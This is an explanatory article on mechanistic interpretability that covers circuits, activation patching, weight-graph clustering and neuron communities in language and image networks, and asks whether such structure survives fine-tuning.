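# Modules and dependency graphs inside neural networks, and whether they survive fine-tuning

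## What counts as a module, a dependency and survival

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes until the outputs are right. Nobody specifies the steps the trained network follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards by analysing its parts. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers try to divide a network into modules, which are groups of units that perform one function together and depend more on each other than on the rest of the network. They also draw dependency graphs, whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show which parts use another part's output. A circuit is a small subgraph that is enough to produce one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

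A map of this kind describes one set of weights, and further training changes them. Most deployed language models go through such training, as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues observe in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), while most research on their mechanisms looks at a single snapshot. If the structure persists, engineers can reuse the map for the next version, along with any monitoring or correction they have built on it. Otherwise, they have to analyze every release afresh. Whether the structure persists depends a good deal on what counts as the same structure, which researchers have not agreed on.

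### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks: attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, and leaving out a normalisation step, layer $l$ does this:

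$$x^{mid} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{mid} + \text{MLP}(x^{mid})$$

The plus signs mean that each block adds to the vector rather than replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and later blocks take their input from it.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance, computes a weighted mixture of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. An MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector and its learned input weights, applies a nonlinear function to get a single number (its activation), and adds a learned output vector scaled by that number to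 the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

Because every output stays in the running sum, any later part can use it. The complete dependency graph therefore has an edge from each part to everything downstream. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the possible senders are the token embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head has three inputs. The query and key determine which positions it reads from, and the value determines what it carries from them. Counted this way, the graph has 32,491 edges (Mahale 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*).

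A node can be an attention head or a whole MLP, but it can also be a single neuron, a feature (a direction in the activations that represents one recognisable property of the input) or a piece of a weight matrix. The size of the nodes matters when comparing two versions of a model, because both can rely on the same head while the weights inside that head differ.

### Finding out which parts matter

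The bluntest test is ablation, in which the experimenter sets a part's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. With either method, the result is hard to interpret. If an ablation stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the part may have handled the landmark, locations in general, or just the fact that the text is English.

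Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part's output with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The patch doesn't change information that the two prompts share. Edges can be patched too. Patching a node changes what every later part receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes the input of only one receiver, so it is a more precise test, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains.

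Patching in the two directions can give different answers. Suppose part C works only if both A and B deliver the right input. Putting a wrong value into A during a good run breaks the behaviour, so A looks necessary. Putting the right value into A during a bad run does nothing, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two inputs, breaking A alone has no visible effect, but fixing A alone restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real models contain "backup heads", which compensate when a main head fails. In one measurement, they restored about 70% of the lost effect. So a head that seems less important after fine-tuning may have stopped performing its function, or it may have gained a backup.

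These tools make claims about modules testable. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a group of neurons is both necessary and sufficient within the layers it occupies. One group in Llama-3.1-8B, with six neurons in six layers, makes the word after "an" start with a vowel. They measured the effect of removing neurons as KL divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution over next tokens moves, with 0 meaning no change. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four others that matter for a large share of all prompts, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053.

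The other half of the definition, that a module depends less on the rest of the network, has to be tested across tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, disabled the neurons most important for one task and measured the damage to other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains, so the separation is a matter of degree.

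Patching needs a separate run for every part, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. First-order attribution estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in a part's activation between two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in that activation. Take an invented neuron with activation $a$, and let the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one be $3a/(1+a)$. On the original prompt $a = 2$, so the preference is 2. On the altered prompt $a = 0.5$, and patching that value in lowers the preference to 1. The true effect is −1. The gradient at $a = 2$ is 1/3, so attribution gives

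$$(0.5 - 2) \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -0.5,$$

half the true size. The curve is flatter at 2 than lower down, and the gradient carries information only about the spot where one measures it. For a replacement by zero the estimate is −0.67 and the truth is −2. Attribution is therefore a way to draw up a shortlist, which interventions then have to confirm. Han and colleagues used it like this. Methods for scoring edges apply the same product to a sender's change in output and a receiver's sensitivity.

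After choosing a circuit, researchers usually test its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's performance remains. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of that performance.

### Ways of training a model further

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the result is the base model. Fine-tuning is any further training on narrower data or for a new goal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The public Tulu-3 models went through all three in that order, starting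 from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traces these models stage by stage.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can serve any of these goals while training fewer numbers. It freezes each original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it as a correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it has 65,536. Continual pretraining resumes next-token prediction on new text, often to add a language or a subject.

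### Four things "the structure survived" can mean

Papers that compare a model before and after such training use at least four criteria:

1. The same nodes matter. The researcher extracts the important parts from both versions and compares the two sets.
2. The same edges matter. The comparison is between connections instead of parts.
3. The old circuit still works. The researcher takes the parts found in the old version, ablates everything else in the new version, and measures what performance is left.
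4. The model carries out the same algorithm, perhaps with other parts doing the steps.

Nodes can survive fine-tuning when the edges between them do not. For example, if head A feeds B and C feeds D before fine-tuning, and afterwards A feeds D and C feeds B, all four nodes have survived but neither original edge has.

Real cases are milder. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models of three to four billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, using prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.82 for important heads and 0.39 to 0.61 for the 50 strongest edges. For the Qwen pair, 28 of the 50 edges were the same. Under a rule fixed in advance, only the overlap of heads determined whether a circuit counted as rewired. All three pairs were therefore classified as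 not rewired, although the edge results for two of them were marked as ambiguous. This conclusion would be less certain if edges counted equally.

A more drastic kind of further training preserves far fewer of a model's strongest edges. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studied models that had switched from writing left to right to filling in masked tokens in any order. The overlap between the 1,000 strongest edges before and after the switch ranged from 0.008 to 0.290, depending on the task and the model.

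In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) give evidence that an old circuit can still work after fine-tuning. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which box. In three fine-tuned versions of the model, the same 72 heads, without adjustment, reached 97%, 89% and 88% of the full model's accuracy. But when the group ran a new search in two of those versions, it found 175 heads, whereas the same search in the base model had found 90 before pruning. Even if all 90 are among the 175, the overlap cannot exceed 90/175, or 0.51. The same pair of models can therefore pass a test of whether the old circuit still works and score only about a half on a test of how much the circuits overlap.

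Tigges and colleagues saw the reverse during the pretraining of Pythia-160m, a small research model, where an algorithm persisted while the components carrying it out changed. In their main task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Name-mover heads carry out the last step, which is to find the right name and copy it. Head 6 in layer 4 took on this role after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly lost it at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The measured importance of each step in the algorithm stayed fairly steady throughout, so comparing only individual heads would have shown a loss even though the algorithm persisted. Tigges and colleagues studied only one simple task in detail, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, might behave differently.

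Behaviour can change even when largely the same heads control it. In the models that Pandere and colleagues studied, tuning cut the share of prompts on which the model accepted a tersely stated falsehood from 0.65–0.87 to 0.22–0.37, with largely the same heads involved. They argue that tools calibrated on a base model should transfer directly to its tuned version. The overlap of heads supports this only in part, because it suggests where to intervene but not how strongly. Their own ablations had weaker effects in the tuned models, which they attribute to those models having less context-following left to lose. For steering particular heads, the more relevant kind of survival is whether the old circuit works in the new model, though an explanation may only need the algorithm to stay the same.

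### Overlap and luck

The overlap figures above are Jaccard indices, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of only 50/150, or 0.33. A difference in size lowers the index too, so some researchers also report containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for the John-and-Mary task from different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 and a median containment of 0.93.

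Some overlap comes from luck. If two random sets each hold a fraction $p$ of all items, they share about $p^2$ of the items and together cover $2p - p^2$, so the expected index is roughly

$$\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The chance level of the index is about 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the edges, the size that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. It is 0.33 for two sets that each contain half of the heads, because on average half of each set's members are also in the other by chance. One can correct for this by subtracting the chance level from the observed index and dividing the result by one minus the chance level. An observed index of 0.40 then becomes 0.38 for the edge sets and 0.10 for the head sets.

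Beating chance is still a weak test, because extraction methods never choose evenly from the whole graph. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small under varied settings, and together they used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges have an expected index of 0.003 if drawn from the whole graph and 0.27 if drawn from those 464. Tied scores can also inflate overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between the top ten heads of two models when a fixed rule ordered equal scores, but much lower overlap when they broke the ties at random.

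A fairer comparison is with the re-extraction baseline, the overlap between two runs of the same method on one unchanged model. This baseline can be well below 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different samples of inputs in each of five models. All the circuits passed the faithfulness test, but edge overlaps between circuits from the same model ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. The edge overlaps of 0.39 to 0.61 that Pandere and colleagues report between base and tuned models fall inside that range. The tasks and circuit sizes differ, so the comparison is loose, but overlaps like these cannot by themselves show that tuning changed any wiring.

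## Clustering the weights of small image networks

A researcher has to choose a behaviour before extracting a circuit. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups looked for modules without first choosing a behaviour, mostly in small image classifiers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) is the central work, and its method needs only the trained weights. If a network has modules, some groups of neurons should have strong connections within the group and weak connections to the rest, and a graph-splitting algorithm should find them.

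### From weights to groups of neurons

Most of the networks were MLPs, which in this literature means whole networks of fully connected layers rather than blocks in a transformer. Filan and colleagues treat every neuron as a node, including the input pixels and the output for each class. An edge connects neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −3 counts as much as one of +3. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out the biases, the constants that a network adds to each neuron's input. In convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image, the nodes are channels, each the output of one filter.

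A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. The volume of a group $X$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and its cut, $W(X,\bar{X})$, is the total strength of the edges between $X$ and the neurons outside it. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into $k$ groups is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

A low value means most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. Dividing by volume discourages the algorithm from splitting off a single weakly connected neuron, because all of that neuron's edges would leave its group, adding the maximum of 1 to the sum.

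Suppose neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ are in one layer and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are in the next. The links $a_1$–$b_1$ and $a_2$–$b_2$ have weight 9, and the links $a_1$–$b_2$ and $a_2$–$b_1$ have weight 1. Every neuron has degree 10, so any pair has volume 20. Grouping the strongly linked pairs cuts the two weak links, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Grouping $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ cuts the two strong links, and the n-cut is 18/20 + 18/20 = 1.8. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it, which is 10% for the first grouping and 90% for the second.

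Well over a thousand neurons can be grouped in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, an approximate method for finding a good grouping. Let $A$ be the table of edge strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds one number per neuron, so every neuron gets $k$ coordinates, and neurons with strong mutual connections tend to land close together. The standard k-means method then sorts the points into $k$ clusters. In the example, the first eigenvector gives all four neurons the same value, so it doesn't separate them. The second gives +1 to $a_1$ and $b_1$ and −1 to $a_2$ and $b_2$, which is the right split. Filan and colleagues set $k$ to 12 for the real networks.

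### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues call a network with a low n-cut absolutely clusterable. A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of structure, because if a layer has a few large weights and many near zero, the algorithm can cut around the large ones wherever they are. So they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffles. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) points out that neuroscientists who study brain networks treat the choice of null model, here the shuffled networks, as part of the method.

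The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Some were trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each step. Filan and colleagues measured the n-cut, pruned the networks by gradually removing 90% of the weights during further training, and then measured it again. They also tested a small CNN on the same data and VGG, a larger CNN, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Each row below averages five networks.

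| Network and training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits, dropout, pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
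| VGG, photographs, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the MLPs had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so training alone changed little. Pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14 in the MLPs without dropout, but it also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks by 0.98, so most of the drop came from having fewer weights. Dropout increased relative clusterability more than pruning did, tripling the gap between the pruned MLPs and their shuffled versions from 0.30 to 0.90.

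Even the best MLP result is far from a clean division. Its n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's connection strength goes to other groups, compared with roughly 86% before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same project, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which also fits the later results.

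Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. The margins were sometimes tiny, such as 4.125 against 4.185 for ResNet-50. Clustering was also less stable in these networks, so k-means needed 100 random starting points instead of the usual 10. For pruned MLPs, the results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but with two groups none of the 40 networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles.

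Some evidence suggests that the structure comes from learning. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not memorise. The n-cut stayed near 10.3, and after pruning the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 such images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised every label and were more clusterable than all their shuffles. It is less clear what the clusters correspond to. Relative clusterability rose when the task was to add two digits shown side by side, which lets a network process each half separately. But networks that learned two unrelated kinds of image had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either kind alone. The group had expected specialised regions to bring the value below both.

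The graph also depends on how the weights are scaled. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it can change the n-cut. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, since training could otherwise have lowered it just by rescaling weights. Comparing n-cuts from two points in training, such as before and after pruning, also doesn't show whether the same neurons stayed together.

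### What drives a neuron and what it affects

A more basic difficulty is deciding which neurons belong together in the first place. Imagine two neurons in a digit classifier that both respond to a closed loop at the top of the image. One raises the score for 9, the other the score for 8. They belong together if a module is a set of neurons with the same causes, but not if it is a set with the same effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity. They compared two measures of each:

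- Covariance (upstream) is high when two neurons' activations rise and fall together, or in opposition, across images.
- Input sensitivity (upstream) is high when small changes to the same pixels move both neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) is high when small changes to either neuron move the same class scores.
- The loss Hessian (downstream) is the second derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial h_i \partial h_j$, where $L$ is the network's error and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two activations. It is large when the effect of one neuron on the error depends on the other.

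Counting the versions with and without normalisation, there are eight measures. For each one, Lange and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of neurons in a hidden layer and searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, $Q$. $Q$ is the share of all similarity that falls within groups, minus the share expected from the neurons' overall similarity levels. They trained 270 small MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using 30 settings of dropout and weight penalties, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy.

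Measures within each family usually produced similar groups, although the upstream measures agreed little in networks with weak penalties or little dropout. Groups from different families had little in common, though the researchers had expected broad agreement. The same divide appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Whether modules appear to survive fine-tuning could therefore depend on which kind of similarity a researcher uses. The weight graph of Filan and colleagues does not separate the two kinds, since it treats a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections alike.

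Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. Instead it raised $Q$ more than any weight penalty did, while the number of groups barely changed. Their explanation is that neurons within a group become near-copies of one another, so that when dropout removes one, another supplies similar information. If the same thing happened in the networks of Filan and colleagues, the widest gaps in the table above partly reflect redundancy rather than groups performing different functions.

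### Tasks whose parts are known

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious that digit recognition divides into meaningful parts, and without known parts, researchers have nothing to check a grouping against. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoided this problem by building tasks from sub-functions they chose themselves.

One of Patil and colleagues' simplest tasks has four binary inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. To see whether trained networks reflected this, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and summed the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths that the task doesn't need were significantly weaker than the others. With two or three hidden layers they found no such difference, even though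 the networks computed the function perfectly, so a network can keep two computations separate without its weight graph showing it. Presumably positive and negative contributions cancelled out, which can't be seen from absolute weights.

Their remedy is to prune until little but the necessary structure remains:

1. Train the network, then use attribution to score each hidden neuron by its estimated effect on the error.
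2. Remove the lowest-scoring neurons and retrain. Repeat until accuracy falls below the original level, then go back one step and try smaller removals.
3. Do the same with individual weights, removing the smallest first.
4. Within each layer, group the neurons that still have paths to the same later neurons, then merge groups in adjacent layers that connect mainly to each other.

The order matters because pruning only the weights failed to isolate a sub-function that several later parts reuse. With the full procedure, networks classifying two side-by-side digits split into two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials, across different widths, depths and random seeds.

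In a harder task, the network had to read two digits and compute three logical functions of them. The method usually recovered the three output modules, and in deeper networks also the two that read the digits, but it tended to group the middle layers into one module. In the logic tasks, the later sub-functions merged into a single module when the network had fewer layers than the task had levels. Many of the failed trials on one logic task had found a valid alternative decomposition, which computes the same outputs through different sub-functions with a few more connections.

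These successes were in the pruned networks. Pruning and retraining can create a separation that the dense network lacked, so *Neural Sculpting* is better evidence about the structure of a task than about the connections in an ordinary trained model.

### Whether a cluster has a function

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what the clusters do by removing one cluster's neurons from one layer at a time. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average weight-based cluster mattered less than a random group. Removing a cluster hardly ever concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing a random group did. Clusters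 usually responded more strongly than random groups to a single image optimised to excite them, which suggests that their neurons detect related features. Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify a group's sub-task or how groups depend on each other.

The approach proved difficult to apply to language models. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a blog post on Meta's OPT models, says of weight-based graph measures that "this doesn't really work", because they don't extend well beyond MLPs. Later methods mostly analyze what a model does when it runs. Some group neurons by their joint influence on the output, and others split the weights into components and test which ones a given output depends on.

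Another response was to train networks to be modular. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes a method that assigns each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. Filan and colleagues had already tried a simpler method. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags and strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag. After pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled networks, with no loss of accuracy. Because the tags were random, a network can be highly clusterable even when its groupings were not derived from the task.

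In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether separating clusters more strongly makes them specialise. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, their best division into two clusters kept only about 60% of the squared weight inside the clusters, compared with 50% expected by chance. They then added a training penalty on connections between clusters. Circuits in the image network trained without the penalty contained 61% more parameters on average than those in the network trained with it. The penalised network's clusters specialised in particular classes, but so did arbitrary groups of neurons in a network trained without the penalty. In Gemma, a language model from Google, clusters showed hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question, with or without the penalty. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the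 clusters may specialise in something finer than the categories they tested. This cannot be determined from the weights alone, which give only the strength of connections between neurons.

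## Finding groups of neurons that work together in language models

Running a model shows which neurons matter at the same time and for which predictions, which can't be read from its weights alone. Researchers have used this information in two ways to look for modules in language models. One is to run the model on ordinary text, group the neurons that tend to matter together, and then investigate what each group does. The other is to choose a set of tasks, find the most important neurons for each, and see which tasks share them. The first method can find functions that nobody thought to test, while the second makes it clearer what a group is for, but its results depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

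### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

Shilov and colleagues started from text. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical pages, and added about half a million chosen for things like code and quiz questions. They call their method neuron community discovery. Its first step scores every MLP neuron at the last token of each prompt:

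$$\text{score}_i = \left| h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial h_i} \right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to its most likely next token. The score is the absolute value of the first-order attribution for replacing $h_i$ with zero. Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives a list of 150 neurons for each prompt. They leave out the last two layers, where importance is spread over more neurons.

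As a check, they looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had tied to arithmetic. The 40 top-scoring neurons of the layer's 14,336 included 17 of the 28 known addition neurons and 14 of the 15 known neurons for questions about weekdays.

The next step is to build a graph in which an edge joins two neurons that appear on the same lists. Weighting edges by the raw count of shared prompts would favour neurons that matter almost everywhere, so each edge is instead weighted by a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what would be expected by chance from each neuron's own frequency. Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance they would share about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 1,000 shared prompts would give a z-score above 300. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts would share about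 100,000 by chance. If they share 101,000, their z-score is only about 3, although the raw count is a hundred times larger. Shilov and colleagues discard edges with a z-score below 8 or fewer than five shared prompts.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for splitting graphs, then looks for the grouping with the highest value of

$$\sum_{C}\Big(\sum_{i<j \in C} w_{ij} - \gamma\,\tfrac{|C|(|C|-1)}{2}\Big),$$

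where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons in the same group $C$. Every pair inside a group costs $\gamma$, so a group pays off only if its average weight per pair is higher than that. A low $\gamma$ gives large groups and a high one gives small groups. Because no single setting suits every function, the researchers ran the algorithm at six, doubling $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. Each run assigns a neuron to one group only, but groups from different runs can overlap. Communities of more than 128 neurons drop out, and 17 "always on" neurons, which make the lists on over 20% of prompts, belong to none.

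Up to this point a community is only a statistical pattern. To find out whether it does anything, Shilov and colleagues ran three tests on another ten million prompts, each time setting neurons to zero at the last token in some or all of the layers that the community occupies:

- Necessity: they remove the community's neurons. The KL divergence from the original prediction must be at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: they remove all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones. The divergence must be at most 0.2.
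- Layer necessity: they remove the community and the others together, again sparing the always-on neurons. The divergence must be at least 0.7.

The sufficiency test would be too easy to pass without the layer test. If a layer contributes nothing on some prompt, deleting almost all of it won't change the prediction, so whichever neurons are left will look sufficient.

### Six neurons for "an"

The community that makes the model follow "an" with a word starting with a vowel passes all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in the article "an". This shows that the community does little else, but not how much of the behaviour it accounts for. To measure that, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the community passed the tests on them. On these prompts, the median was 4.99 when they removed the community's six neurons, and 0.053 when they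 kept only those six and four always-on neurons in the same layers. The model's top prediction had an average probability of 0.57, which changed by an average of 0.42 when the six were removed and 0.08 when only the ten were kept. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", removing the six changes the prediction from "essential" to "crucial".

Removing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons caused median damage of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. One possible reason is that when only the six are removed, the remaining neurons still favour words that fit the meaning, such as "crucial", whatever letter they start with. On some prompts the six were not needed. Without them, the model still completed "To give you an" with "example", presumably because it has learned the whole phrase.

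On 100 of the prompts where the community passed, Shilov and colleagues also tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons, with the rest of those layers switched off. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself, and adding one in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07, about as good as all six. Removing any one neuron from the full set, even the strongest, changed almost nothing. Removing both the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third, in layer 12, raised it to 2.20. The researchers call this "redundant voting".

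Someone who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Fine-tuning could likewise disable the most important one with hardly any effect on behaviour, and someone comparing individual neurons would record a loss even though the group still worked. Other groups are less able to tolerate the loss of a neuron. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

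### How much the communities cover

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if some community passes the three tests in at least one layer. The communities explain 10.3% of held-out prompts by this standard, 8.7% if one community must account for at least four layers at once, and 3.3% if it must account for at least twelve. Even then, the explanation covers only the MLP neurons in those layers at the last token, while the attention heads and the other layers run as usual.

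Some of this coverage doesn't depend on finding the right groups. In a smaller experiment that used a million prompts to find communities, the researchers swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which kept each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled community can probably pass when it contains one neuron that produces most of the effect. The grouping itself therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of the coverage.

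The result is inconclusive for the other nine in ten prompts. The computation may be spread over too many neurons, or the method may have missed a group because the data had too few relevant prompts or the algorithm put the group's neurons in different communities. The method also can't find groups that work across token positions, such as one where some neurons read the numbers in "2+5=" and others then add them.

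The communities mostly handle small, common tasks. The researchers had a language model sort 5,281 communities by function, but they caution that its labels may be wrong or too broad, so the percentages are rough. Of these communities, 42.3% completed common phrases such as "each other", and nearly a fifth raised or lowered the probability of particular words. Only 2.9% handled grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Another 3.7% handled retrieval and computation. One of the most general communities, found without anyone defining multiplication in advance, is a set of 42 neurons in four layers that contributes to "2*8=", to finding the factors of 799, and to converting 112 kilometres into 68 miles.

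### Neurons that are active on the same texts

A simpler approach groups neurons by how active they are, without using the gradient. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used it on three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 7,000 texts from seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation. For every neuron and text, they averaged the size of the activation over all tokens. They then standardised each neuron's averages so that neurons with usually large activations wouldn't dominate. This gives a table $A$ with a row per neuron and a column per text.

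Their method, ULCMOD, divides the rows and the columns at the same time. It looks for $K$ modules, each pairing a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of texts $S_k$, that maximise the product of two quantities:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

The first, $\xi$, is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. By itself it would favour one huge module and several tiny ones, so $B$, the harmonic mean of the module sizes in neuron–text pairs, penalises uneven sizes. Two modules of 50 pairs each give a $B$ of 50, while modules of 99 and 1 give about 2.

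There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and improves it. It holds the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest product. Then it holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts, and it repeats both steps until nothing moves. Like any search of this kind, it can stop at a division that no single move improves, even if a better one exists.

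Every neuron must belong to exactly one module, so the lack of overlap between modules isn't evidence that functions are separate in the model. A neuron that helps with both mathematics and code must go into a single module, and so must a neuron that does nothing in particular. The researcher also chooses $K$, and $B$ pushes the modules towards equal size. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so ten modules average about 53,000 each, compared with the limit of 128 that Shilov and colleagues set.

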